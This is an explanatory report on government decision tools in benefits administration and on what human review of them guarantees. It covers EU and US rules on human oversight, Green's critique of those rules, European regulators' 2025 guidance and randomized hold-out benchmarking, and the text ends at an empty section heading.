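# Benchmarking government AI tools against human decisions, and what a human reviewer guarantees

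## Decision tools in government and the places a person can occupy

Government agencies decide enormous numbers of individual cases, such as whether a worker who lost a job receives benefits, a family qualifies for food assistance, or a patient keeps public health insurance. In the United States, they decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). The officials who decide these cases, called adjudicators, increasingly work with decision tools, meaning software that flags, scores, recommends, drafts or decides at some point in the handling of a case. Some tools apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Others are statistical models trained on past cases, and the newest use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban,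 2025) treats all of these as one family because a faulty rule and a faulty model do similar damage. Either can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases, and either can make the cause hard to find and the decision hard to contest.

The usual answer to worries about such mistakes is to keep a person in the process. An agency needs evidence to know whether that person catches the mistakes, and whether the tool, with or without its reviewer, does better than officials did before it was introduced. That evidence has to include how well people decide the same kind of case without the tool.

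### One claim and the tools it can meet

Unemployment insurance pays US workers who lose a job through no fault of their own. Suppose an aide at a care home leaves her job and files a claim with her state. She writes that she quit, and mentions in passing that the home never had enough staff and that she felt unsafe. An adjudicator must decide, under state and federal law, whether she earned enough in the qualifying period and whether she left through no fault of her own. The state notifies her employer, who replies that she walked out for no reason. The accounts conflict, so the adjudicator must question one or both sides, wait for answers, and perhaps ask again. This fact-finding can take weeks, according to Magesh and colleagues, who studied it with Colorado's labor department. A layoff that the employer does not dispute may need almost no fact-finding. Either side can appeal the result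 to an administrative law judge. State and federal quality teams also re-examine a random sample of determinations every quarter.

Before the aide files a claim, a chatbot on the agency's website may answer her questions about eligibility. Once she files, her claim is likely to go first through fraud detection software, which compares it with other records, checks her identity and documents, and either flags the claim or lets it pass. Depending on the agency, a flag may prompt a request for papers or lead straight to an accusation. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated system in Michigan accused nearly 40,000 applicants of fraud, with an error rate of 93 percent. Magesh and colleagues put the number of false accusations at more than 20,000.

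A tool may return a risk score instead of a flag. The score is a number for how likely something is, and someone must choose the cutoff at which it has consequences. Tools often use such scores to recommend a decision or action. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of employment services in which a model predicts a job seeker's chance of finding work, the software recommends a measure such as a training course, and an official makes the final choice. For the aide's claim, a recommendation might read "deny, voluntary quit."

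The Colorado tool helps adjudicators less directly, by suggesting questions to ask. One language model processes the claim materials and lists topics worth following up, such as a point on which the worker and employer disagree. The adjudicator picks among them and can add instructions. A second model then drafts questions, which the adjudicator edits, deletes or supplements. The software never proposes an outcome, but it still has influence over one. If nobody asks the aide what made her feel unsafe, her file records only that she quit.

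Automatic decisions are at the far end, and claims based on undisputed layoffs are an obvious candidate for them. Ho and colleagues describe three waves of tools in state benefit agencies: fraud detection, chatbots, and then assistance with adjudication. The third wave includes what some states call "auto-adjudication." One state claimed that its system had learned all the eligibility rules on its own and cleared a massive backlog within a month, but Ho and colleagues regard such experiments as largely unexamined.

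### Why agencies want them

During the pandemic, state unemployment agencies faced up to 33 times their normal volume of claims, Ho and colleagues report. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff but got 42 percent more. For much of 2020, over a third of applicants waited more than a month for benefits. Officials make mistakes in calmer years too. In 2023, agencies handled nearly half of food-assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. Outcomes may also depend more on which adjudicator handles a case than on its facts. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add a motive for using decision tools that agencies are less eager to mention, which is to cut program costs, sometimes by lowering benefits.

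Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, is the current example. A July 2025 federal law requires many adults to work, attend school or volunteer for 80 hours a month to be covered, starting January 1, 2027, unless they qualify for an exemption, according to Searchlight New Mexico. The requirement applies in 44 states, counting the District of Columbia, according to *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law*, a tracker from the health policy research organization KFF. It mainly affects the Medicaid expansion, which covered about 20 million people in June 2025. States must now recheck eligibility at least every six months.

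*An Early Look at Policy Decisions* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of state officials from early 2026. Six states planned to use AI to help administer the work requirement, and 21 had not decided. Of the six, five planned to use it to process documents and match data, four to support eligibility staff, and three to deal with clients directly. Two planned to search medical claims for codes showing that a person is too frail for the requirement. Officials in focus groups expected data matching to settle the cases of 60 to 80 percent of current enrollees. The rest would need some other check, but only 14 states planned to expand staff capacity.

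By the end of November, the federal government had allowed states to delay denials under the new Medicaid work requirement until July 1. States have until December 11 to choose whether to delay, and they must still determine from January who meets the requirement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). A state that delays could use those months to test a new tool, since a wrong finding about someone's work would not yet end that person's coverage.

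Nebraska started early, in May, and refused to continue coverage for 533 people. Of these, 43 did not meet the work requirement, and the other 490 had not sent in the information. Nobody knows how many of the 490 were eligible, so the count of denials does not show how many people were ineligible.

### In, on and alongside the loop

Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that "keep a human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector AI policy. In their study of consumer lending, *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) found that the phrase has no agreed definition across disciplines. It helps to ask who sees the tool's output, when they see it, and what they can do about it.

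A human in the loop sees each output before it takes effect, and either must approve it or can change it. The aide's adjudicator opens the file and finds "deny, voluntary quit," but nothing happens to the aide until the adjudicator acts. The European Commission defines this role as "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system," a standard that Züger and colleagues note the Commission itself thought neither possible nor desirable. An adjudicator may get a finished decision to keep or change, or may treat the output as one piece of evidence among several. The adjudicator's power can also be nominal, if they simply approve whatever the system recommends.

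A human on the loop supervises the tool. The denial goes out to the aide without anyone reading it first, but the supervisor monitors results such as the numbers of denials, complaints and successful appeals, and can step in, suspend the tool or move a cutoff. This helps the aide only if the supervisor notices her case or a pattern that includes it.

A human alongside the loop decides cases without seeing the tool's output. If a random draw selects the aide's claim, an adjudicator decides it using only the application and the employer's reply. Analysts can then compare decisions made with and without the tool. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, proposed that agencies reserve a random set of cases for manual decision, and called this prospective benchmarking.

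A person in the loop is there to stop a bad decision from reaching a claimant, and a person on the loop is there to stop the tool from making many more. A person working alongside the tool is there to measure how accurate, fast and consistent officials are without the software. The adjudicator who decides the aide's claim without seeing the tool's output supplies this human baseline, though she does not correct the tool's decisions in other cases. A reviewer in the loop cannot supply it, because he has already seen what the tool proposed and his decision may be influenced by it. An agency can have both arrangements, but having one is not evidence that it has the other.

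People also want more than accuracy from a human decision-maker. Züger and colleagues report that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors list nine roles for the person in the loop, including protecting the dignity of those affected, answering for the result, and serving as a mere "warm body." A benchmark measures how well someone performs the corrective role, but it doesn't determine whether a claimant is owed a human decision regardless of accuracy.

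### Errors by the tool, errors by the reviewer

What counts as a false positive depends on what the tool looks for, so a false positive rate means little to a reader who does not know what the tool is meant to find. If a fraud tool flags the aide's honest claim, that is a false positive. If it misses a man who draws benefits while working an undeclared full-time job, that is a false negative. The labels swap for a tool that picks out eligible people for automatic approval, as a Medicaid agency might want. An eligible person whom that tool fails to pick is a false negative.

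When a tool produces a score, moving the cutoff usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* describes an article in which Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy treat the choice of cutoff as a value judgment. They want state programs, not vendors, to make that choice, and to minimize wrongful loss of coverage. Federal incentives give states a reason to do the opposite. From 2029, states with an eligibility error rate above 3 percent face financial penalties, and the rate counts only ineligible people who are kept enrolled.

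Reviewers also err in two directions. Suppose the tool recommends denying the aide's claim, but her file contains a dated letter to her manager about an assault on the ward. An adjudicator who approves the denial because the tool proposed it shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence. A missing flag can mislead in the same way, as when an adjudicator does not look closely at a plainly altered pay stub because the tool did not flag the claim. The opposite error is distrust of a sound tool, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. An adjudicator shows it if the tool correctly recommends paying the aide but they deny her claim because they remember the tool's mistake last month. The adjudicator has the same formal power in each case, and a rule requiring someone to review the output does not determine how they use it. Warning staff against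 one error may push them toward the other.

### Three questions to keep apart

People arguing about these systems tend to mix up whether the tool is accurate, whether the reviewer improves on it, and whether the system as a whole is better than what it replaced.

Measuring accuracy requires a reference decision that the evaluator treats as correct, such as an independent panel's verdict on the aide's claim. The reviewer's contribution is the difference between the tool's errors and the errors left after review, and it can be negative. Officials have information that the software lacks, but they also bring their own biases and aims. In an experiment on a machine-learning benchmark dataset, Tschiatschek and colleagues found that an overseer who could change only a limited number of recommendations still significantly affected the results, and that effect can work against the tool's goals. Comparing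 the results with the old process requires the human baseline.

Human review can reduce a tool's errors and still leave an agency with worse decisions than its staff would have made without the tool. In a hypothetical example, a tool gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. Reviewers correct 40 of those errors but change 15 right outputs to wrong ones, which leaves 75 errors. If the same adjudicators would have made 60 errors on their own, the tool has made the agency's decisions worse. If they would have made 200, even the unreviewed tool would have been a large improvement. Reviewers changed 55 outputs in both cases, an override rate of 5.5 percent, so the agency can calculate that rate from its logs without learning whether the tool improved its decisions.

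In the Colorado project, Magesh and colleagues compared fact-finding questions from the language model alone, from adjudicators working with it, and from adjudicators working unaided on the same kind of historical claims. Quality-assurance staff judged the results. The tool substantially improved on the agency's historical record, and adjudicators rated it highly. But it improved neither quality nor efficiency compared with the unaided adjudicators in the trial, though it may have reduced differences between adjudicators. An agency with only the historical comparison and the adjudicators' ratings would have seemed to have good reason to adopt it.

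## What laws and policies promise when they require a human

Legislators and regulators in many countries now require a person to take part when software helps decide a case. An agency can satisfy some of these rules just by having someone present. Others require a reviewer who is competent or has the authority to change the result, and some regulators also ask whether the reviewer has enough time. Rules that require an agency to prove its reviewers catch mistakes are very hard to find.

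### Article 22 and decisions made "solely" by software

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them, as a denial of benefits does, or affects them to a similar degree. If the care home aide lived in the EU, an agency could leave her claim entirely to software only if this was necessary for a contract, she had explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorized it.

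The guarantee of human intervention is least definite when a law authorizes the automated decision, which is the basis a benefits agency would normally rely on. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, notes that Article 22 spells out a right to human intervention for decisions based on a contract or on consent. An authorizing law must contain suitable safeguards, but national legislators choose them.

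Article 22 also doesn't specify what the human reviewer has to do. Read literally, it might not cover a denial that an adjudicator approved with one click. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap with joint guidelines that require the reviewer to have the competence and authority to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes a similar warning from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office that an agency cannot escape Article 22 by having someone rubber-stamp the output.

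The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a December 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A bank had turned down a loan applicant for whom SCHUFA had calculated a credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if adjudicators deny nearly every claim above some risk score, the score may count as the decision even though an official signs each denial. The Court didn't set a threshold for how strongly the bank must rely on the score.

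The Dutch tax administration faced this uncertainty over software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for a closer look. The state's lawyer advised in March 2024 that such selection could well amount to automated decision-making. The government then asked the data protection authority, which replied that October in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). A motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, took the reply to make meaningful human intervention and regular checks for discrimination conditions for complying with Article 22, but the government told the chamber that the authority had written its conditions for risk selection that falls outside the Article 22 ban. On the government's reading, a flag that only sends the aide's file to an investigator may not trigger Article 22, in which case any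 duty to have a person review the flag would need another legal basis.

### Rules that describe the reviewer

The EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. Its rules for high-risk systems cover software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Article 14 requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires an agency to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers correct. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such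 as benefits and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Canada's federal directive on automated decisions requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, decisions with a high or very high impact must include specific points at which people intervene, and a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires staff training at those levels. A 2020 Washington State law lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review" by people who have the competence and authority to overrule the software.

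US federal policy has put more weight on testing. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. Agencies also had to train its operators, provide human oversight, and give people a way to appeal. These requirements are more demanding than a person's signature, but the tests concern the tool's performance and risks. An agency could pass them without knowing its reviewers' detection rate, meaning the share of the tool's wrong outputs that they correct. The memorandum also addressed federal agencies, while a state agency decides the aide's claim.

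| Rule | Person present | Competence | Authority to change the result | Enough time | Proof that review works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, text alone | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Joint EU guidelines on Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Canada's directive, 2021 version | For high impacts | Training | Yes | No | No |
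| Washington facial recognition law | For high impacts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | Training | Yes | No | Tests of the tool |

A missing entry for time matters because even an adjudicator who is well trained and formally free to reject "deny, voluntary quit" will probably not find the aide's letter about the assault if she has four minutes for the file.

### Green's argument that the requirement backfires

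Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court rulings about risk assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted them by what they emphasize. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He found the documents through news stories, academic literature and searches for recent legislation, and chose the US risk tools because they were controversial. His counts are therefore not an estimate of how common each kind of rule is.

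He starts with the purpose of these policies. Officials want the consistency of software without its errors, biases and rigidity, and they count on a person to correct those flaws. The policies can work only if people can do this.

Green then argues that people can't do it under any of the three approaches. A ban on solely automated decisions changes little in high-stakes areas, where an official usually makes the final decision already, and it gives agencies a reason to add a nominal reviewer elsewhere. Many of these laws let people ask for human review after an automated decision, but the person who has to ask has already been harmed and may not know the right exists.

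Green reads the research as showing that people use their discretion badly, following wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones, so that overriding the software tends to make decisions worse. The experiments behind this claim need to be examined separately because they differ greatly in who the reviewers were and what they had to judge.

He finds that the documents set no standard for telling when review is "meaningful", but they point to three requirements. Reviewers must be free to overrule the tool, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the tool. Officials in most high-stakes settings can already overrule the tool. Explanations of how software reached its result often fail to help people spot errors and can make them trust a wrong answer more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

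Green's second and more political conclusion from this is that the requirement makes faulty tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court acknowledged doubts about the score but relied on judges to use their discretion and read a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any. In his view, the court also had little evidence that a judge's oversight would make COMPAS trustworthy if it wasn't already.

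The requirement also shifts blame to lower-ranking employees. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the software vendors and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. He and the vendors had chosen to put it into use, but the detective and his commanding officer faced discipline.

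Later evidence can test only the claim about ability, and Green cites an exception to it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the erroneous scores that their screening tool produced. Much of his other evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which the reviewer can't check at the time. An adjudicator who decides whether the aide had good reason to quit can read the letter and call the employer. If someone does review the file, a tool's mistake may be easier to catch in that kind of work than in forecasting.

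Even if the claim about ability is true, the claim about legitimacy may not be, because it also depends on what governments would have done if nobody had offered them a human reviewer as reassurance. *Loomis* and Detroit show how officials defend a tool once they have it, but not that governments would have rejected it without that reassurance. An agency under heavy pressure to cut a backlog might have bought the tool anyway.

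### Justification first, then approval

Green wants agencies to earn permission to use the software through a two-stage process, rather than remove the reviewers and let it run.

In the first, the agency writes a report that justifies the tool. The agency starts by ruling out uses that should be off limits however accurate the software is; Green's examples include predictive policing. For any other use, it asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is, given the stakes and the results of rigorous, open tests. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the software, and too much human involvement might make the decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the tool only to the extent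 that research shows it improves their decisions.

In unemployment insurance, this would separate cases that an agency might otherwise send through the same software. A claim after an undisputed layoff needs little judgment, and a well-tested tool could handle most of the work. The aide's claim depends on conflicting accounts and on what counts as a good reason to quit, so an adjudicator would decide it unless the agency had evidence that the tool helped.

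If people and software will work together, the report must also contain evidence about how they do so. Green proposes cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public to find where the collaboration fails, then laboratory studies with the officials who would use the tool. After adopting the tool, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race. In 2022 he found no policy that required agencies to evaluate people and tool together before deployment.

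In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. A city could copy Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's permission for surveillance technology since 2018. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them.

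Green's demand for evidence about how people and the tool perform together is one of the easier parts of his argument to defend, because it addresses the gap in the existing rules. He accepts that this evidence could favor review. For example, asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer can improve results. But experiments with laypeople may have little bearing on adjudicators with ten years of experience, and even officials may behave differently in a laboratory than with a full queue of claims.

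His default can also be challenged because it places the burden of proof on the tool, while the existing human process never had to meet any such test. Officials working without software also deny benefits wrongly, so people are harmed while a tool goes through a long approval process. Green replies that an agency can turn down a tool and still reform the old process in other ways. That is true, but the agencies most tempted by software are often the ones that couldn't hire enough staff.

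Green offers no evidence that the approval stage works, a weakness he would not accept in human review. A council can lack the expertise to see that a vendor's test was flawed, and most claimants will never comment on a proposed regulation. He concedes that involving the public properly remains an open challenge. The better argument for this stage is that some questions are not about accuracy. A city may not want a surveillance tool even if it is perfectly accurate, and adding alert reviewers would not settle that question.

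### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lawyers who study the same rules, describe the mistake somewhat differently in *Humans in the Loop*. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap," after an old engineering formula for dividing up work, "men are better at, machines are better at." Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to do something that an algorithm does badly, such as understanding unusual circumstances, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both.

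A human reviewer and software can also interfere with each other. An adjudicator may notice that an account of an understaffed ward suggests a reason to quit, but only if she has time to read the file and ask questions. Software that delivers finished recommendations tends to raise the number of files she has to clear each day, which leaves her less time to exercise the judgment the agency added her for. She may also slow the process down or introduce biases that the software didn't have.

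The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Boeing assumed that its software would make routine adjustments to the aircraft's stabilizer and that pilots would handle anything unusual. But pilots had too little training and information about the system, and two planes crashed after their pilots struggled to override it when it pushed the nose down.

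Crootof and her co-authors take no position on delegating decisions to software, and they say they disagree with one another about it. They advise regulating the whole system of person, machine and organization, as regulators of railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices already do. Green wants to make it harder for governments to adopt a tool, while Crootof and her co-authors are more concerned with what the law requires after someone has decided to combine a tool with a person, and above all with whether anyone has stated what purpose the person is meant to serve.

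### What the person is for

Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine kinds of role:

- Corrective: catching errors and biases, and adjusting for situations the software was not built for.
- Resilience: taking over or stopping the system when it fails.
- Justificatory: giving reasons for the decision.
- Dignitary: treating the person affected as someone owed human attention.
- Accountability: bearing legal or moral responsibility.
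- Stand-in: showing that someone has done something about the risk, or representing human values in the process.
- Friction: slowing decisions down.
- "Warm body": keeping people in jobs.
- Interface: helping the people affected to deal with the system.

Green's evidence is almost entirely about whether reviewers correct errors. Suppose the agency found that its adjudicators corrected hardly any of the tool's wrong denials. That would be a serious failure for the aide if her denial was wrong, but it would not justify dismissing the adjudicators, because one of them might still hear her account and explain which rule her claim was denied under. A claimant can reasonably want those things even from someone who is no more accurate than the software. Conversely, an adjudicator who catches most errors may send letters that nobody can understand.

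Each job needs its own evidence. An agency could check whether adjudicators give reasons by comparing its denial letters with the grounds for its decisions. To assess responsibility, it would have to ask whether the official who signs had the power and information to decide otherwise, and whether managers are held accountable for their choice of tool. Dignity is harder to measure, but claimants can report whether anyone listened to them.

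A reviewer who fails to correct errors also serves some of the other purposes less well. If an adjudicator approves "deny, voluntary quit" without investigating and then writes a paragraph to justify it, the aide receives an explanation that played no part in the decision. If the adjudicator had no realistic chance of spotting the mistake, blaming him for it is unfair and excuses the people who chose the software. Treating claimants with respect and slowing decisions down depend much less on accuracy. A legislature that wants a person for those reasons can say so, and shouldn't present the requirement as a guarantee against error.

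### What regulators asked for in 2025

In 2025, two European authorities tried to describe when human review is genuine. The Dutch authority wanted to help organizations work out when human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, so it focused mainly on whether the reviewer has room for genuine judgment. The EDPS set legal interpretation aside and looked at results. It defines oversight as meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible positive impact, such as preventing harm. An adjudicator who studies every file carefully but usually changes decisions that were correct might meet the Dutch authority's standard but could not meet the EDPS's.

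Their lists of conditions overlap a good deal. The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research: the reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and "fitting intentions," meaning a commitment to protecting the people affected. It includes intentions because organizations can distort them. For example, reviewers with a target for the number of cases closed may stop looking for mistakes they know how to find.

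Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens divides its draft into people, technology, process and governance, and presents most of it as questions for an agency to answer. These include whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, whether they can obtain facts it did not use, and whether they have a daily quota. The authority does not specify how many minutes a review should take, because that depends on the decision, but it says that less time makes review less meaningful. It also wants reviewers to be able to reject an output without fear of punishment, while the organization still checks the quality of their work. These aims conflict somewhat, and the authority warns that monitoring reviewers can discourage them from questioning the software.

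The EDPS recommends that systems explain their decisions, which is hard to reconcile with research it reports in which explanations made people rely on wrong recommendations. The Dutch authority expects review to be easier to organize for tools that follow fixed rules than for machine learning, because people can trace the rules. That is probably right when one reviewer checks one file, but less so when a faulty rule affects a whole caseload.

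None of this creates a new legal duty. The Dutch data protection authority's announcement, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), offers the final guidance of July 2025 as practical help. It leaves open when an outcome counts as a "decision" and when it affects someone significantly, which were the points in dispute over Dutch risk selection. A policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), nevertheless describes the guidance as requiring clear interfaces and manageable workloads.

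Both authorities propose ways to check whether reviewers are paying attention. The Dutch draft suggests "mystery shopping," in which the organization slips in misleading data or wrong outputs and sees whether reviewers object. The EDPS describes a similar practice in airport security, where software projects fictional weapons onto X-ray images and immediately tells screeners whether they missed one. An agency can use planted errors to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, at least for the kinds of error it thought to plant. The EDPS also passes on a proposal that organizations publish the results of their human oversight tests.

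Other checks in the guidance are weaker than they look. The Dutch authority suggests tracking the override rate, but only as a starting point. The EDPS discusses having people review a sample of automated decisions when there are too many to read. It cautions that the harm may already have happened by then, and that people outside the sample get no protection. This kind of review also doesn't provide a human baseline.

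The Dutch draft comes closest to supplying one. It suggests giving reviewers some cases to decide without the algorithm, and mixing in people the software did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume every file is suspicious. An agency could then compare the reviewers' decisions with the algorithm's output. The authority intends this mainly to keep reviewers alert and to test whether they have room for judgment. It does not ask that the cases decided without the algorithm be chosen at random, or that an independent reference decision settle disagreements between the reviewer and the software.

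## Prospective benchmarking: people decide a random sample without the tool

Engstrom and Ho's 2020 proposal centers on the random draw that the Dutch guidance lacks. They had recently led a study of about 140 federal agencies for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises other agencies. Nearly half of those agencies had experimented with AI, they and their colleagues reported in *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (2020). Testing lagged behind. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was using software to read investment advisers' disclosures and flag the risky ones. Engstrom and Ho knew of no serious attempt to compare its results with an investigator's independent judgment, particularly for the disclosures it had not flagged.

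### Switching the tool off at random

The proposal borrows from the way developers test a machine learning model. They hold back some of the data, train the model on the rest, and then measure how it performs on the data they held back. An agency that adopts a tool would likewise hold back some of its cases, and officials would decide those without the tool.

Suppose the aide's state introduces software that recommends whether to pay a claim. As claims arrive, a computer picks perhaps one in twenty at random and switches the recommendation off. It has to do this before anyone sees the output or opens the file, because staff who could choose the claims might choose easy ones. If the aide's claim is one of these, the adjudicator acts as the "human alongside the loop", questioning her and her employer and deciding the claim as he would have before the software was introduced.

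After some months, the agency compares how often the decisions in each group were right, how long they took, whether some claimants fared worse than others, and whether the tool makes any kind of mistake that people don't. The agency assigned claims to the groups at random, so a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the tool. The agency can then correct the tool or withdraw it.

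Engstrom and Ho apply prospective benchmarking to three federal tools. At the Social Security Administration, a program called Insight checks administrative judges' draft decisions on disability benefits for errors. The agency would turn Insight off for a random set of cases and compare the results with decisions made while it was on. The Patent and Trademark Office has piloted software that finds existing logos resembling a new one. Its examiners would review a random set of applications without the software.

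The SEC would have more work, because its investigators would have to fully investigate a subset of cases without the software's risk scores. Hiding the scores would not be enough, because a regulator learns about violations only where it investigates. If the software rates a firm as low risk and nobody investigates it, the firm appears clean in the records whether or not it broke the law.

Engstrom and Ho call the scheme easy to implement, because an agency introducing a tool still has the old process running. That is true during the changeover, but less so once the agency has reassigned staff and retired the forms and databases they used.

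The comparison also needs a reference decision. If adjudicators deny 30 percent of claims unaided and 38 percent with the tool, the tool has changed their decisions, but it may have helped them find more ineligible claims or harmed more people like the aide.

### Why the usual checks fall short

Looking back at what happened after a tool arrived is simpler, but other things change at the same time. Some states reported fewer calls to their unemployment call centers after launching chatbots. Ho and colleagues point out that many launches came at the peak of pandemic demand, when calls were likely to fall anyway.

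Comparing offices that use a tool with offices that don't has a similar flaw. The Social Security Administration had software that grouped similar cases so that staff could specialize. It compared branches that had volunteered to use the method with branches that had refused. Managers who volunteer for a new method may also be trying to reduce errors in other ways. Engstrom and Ho conclude that nobody could separate the effect of the software from that of the management.

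Many reformers prefer an impact assessment, in which an agency sets out a tool's likely effects, usually before adopting it. The agency then has to predict how the tool will behave without having seen it at work, much as regulators must estimate the costs and benefits of a rule that nobody has yet had to follow. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, add that evaluation after deployment is scarce, so there is little basis for knowing whether earlier checks still hold once a system is in use. ACUS (2024), a report on the Administrative Conference's website, lists dependence on risk assessment and the absence of clear performance standards as potential weaknesses of current AI governance. A hold-out could supply evidence from actual use each time an agency renews its assessment, and Engstrom and Ho see it as a natural extension of impact assessment.

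Courts see a tool only after someone has sued, and usually through one person's case. In Arkansas, nurses used to assess how many hours of care a disabled Medicaid recipient needed. The state replaced their assessments with an algorithm, and recipients sued. Their lawyer obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout that was extremely hard to scrutinize. The court stopped the agency from using it because the state had failed to notify people of the change, so nobody had to establish whether the algorithm assigned hours better or worse than the nurses. When an agency invites public comment on a proposed tool, it may retrain the model afterwards, so that the version people commented on is no longer the one in use.

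Engstrom and Ho also consider an oversight board inside the agency, with senior staff, academics and groups such as disability advocates. They like much about the idea, including the chance for officials to learn from other agencies. But a board takes staff and money from agencies that are short of both, and it would struggle to judge a tool without data on how officials performed with and without it. A hold-out could provide that data without access to the software's code, which helps when a contractor owns the code or when even its engineers cannot explain a particular output.

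### Running the tool silently

Turning the tool off for some cases lets an agency compare officials working alone with officials using the tool. The agency can learn more by still running the software on those cases and hiding the output from everyone who handles them. Engstrom and Ho mention reviewers "blinded" to the software's determinations, but they don't develop the idea.

Agencies can hide a tool's output from some staff during live work. In Allegheny County, the staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a risk score and use it to decide which reports to investigate first. The caseworkers who then visit the home do not see the score, because a high one might lead them to find what it predicted. Engstrom (2024) praises this precaution in *The Automated State*.

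In a hypothetical test, 1,000 claims go to adjudicators who see the tool's recommendation and 1,000 go to adjudicators who don't. The tool still records a recommendation for each claim in the second group. A panel then determines the right answer for every claim. The tool is wrong about 100 claims in each group.

| Who decides | Errors where the tool is wrong (100 claims) | Errors where the tool is right (900 claims) | All errors |
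|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Officials alone | 30 | 135 | 165 |
| Officials with the tool | 60 | 27 | 87 |

From the last two totals alone, the agency would know that using the tool had nearly halved its errors. With the first total, it would also know that the reviewers help, since they leave fewer errors than the software would make on its own.

The second column shows that the tool also caused errors. Where it was wrong, adjudicators who could not see its answer made 30 errors, and those who could see it made 60. The wrong recommendation therefore misled them in about 30 claims that they would otherwise have decided correctly, possibly including the aide's. Where the tool was right, it prevented 108 errors.

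An agency could calculate the tool's own error rate from ordinary cases if its system saves each recommendation before the adjudicator acts. Without the silent run, however, it could not identify the held-out claims on which the tool would have failed. It would know that reviewers missed 60 wrong recommendations, but not whether those claims were hard for everybody. If they were, adjudicators need more time or better evidence. If seeing the recommendation leads adjudicators into error, the agency could ask them to record a preliminary decision first, or show the recommendation only for the kinds of claim where it helps.

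The Colorado trial made a similar three-way comparison using historical claims. Some tools fit the design less well. A trademark search produces no decision, so the office could check only whether the hidden results included the conflicting logos that an examiner found. A chatbot that responds to officials' prompts produces no output to record until someone enters a prompt.

### Officials whom the tool has already shaped

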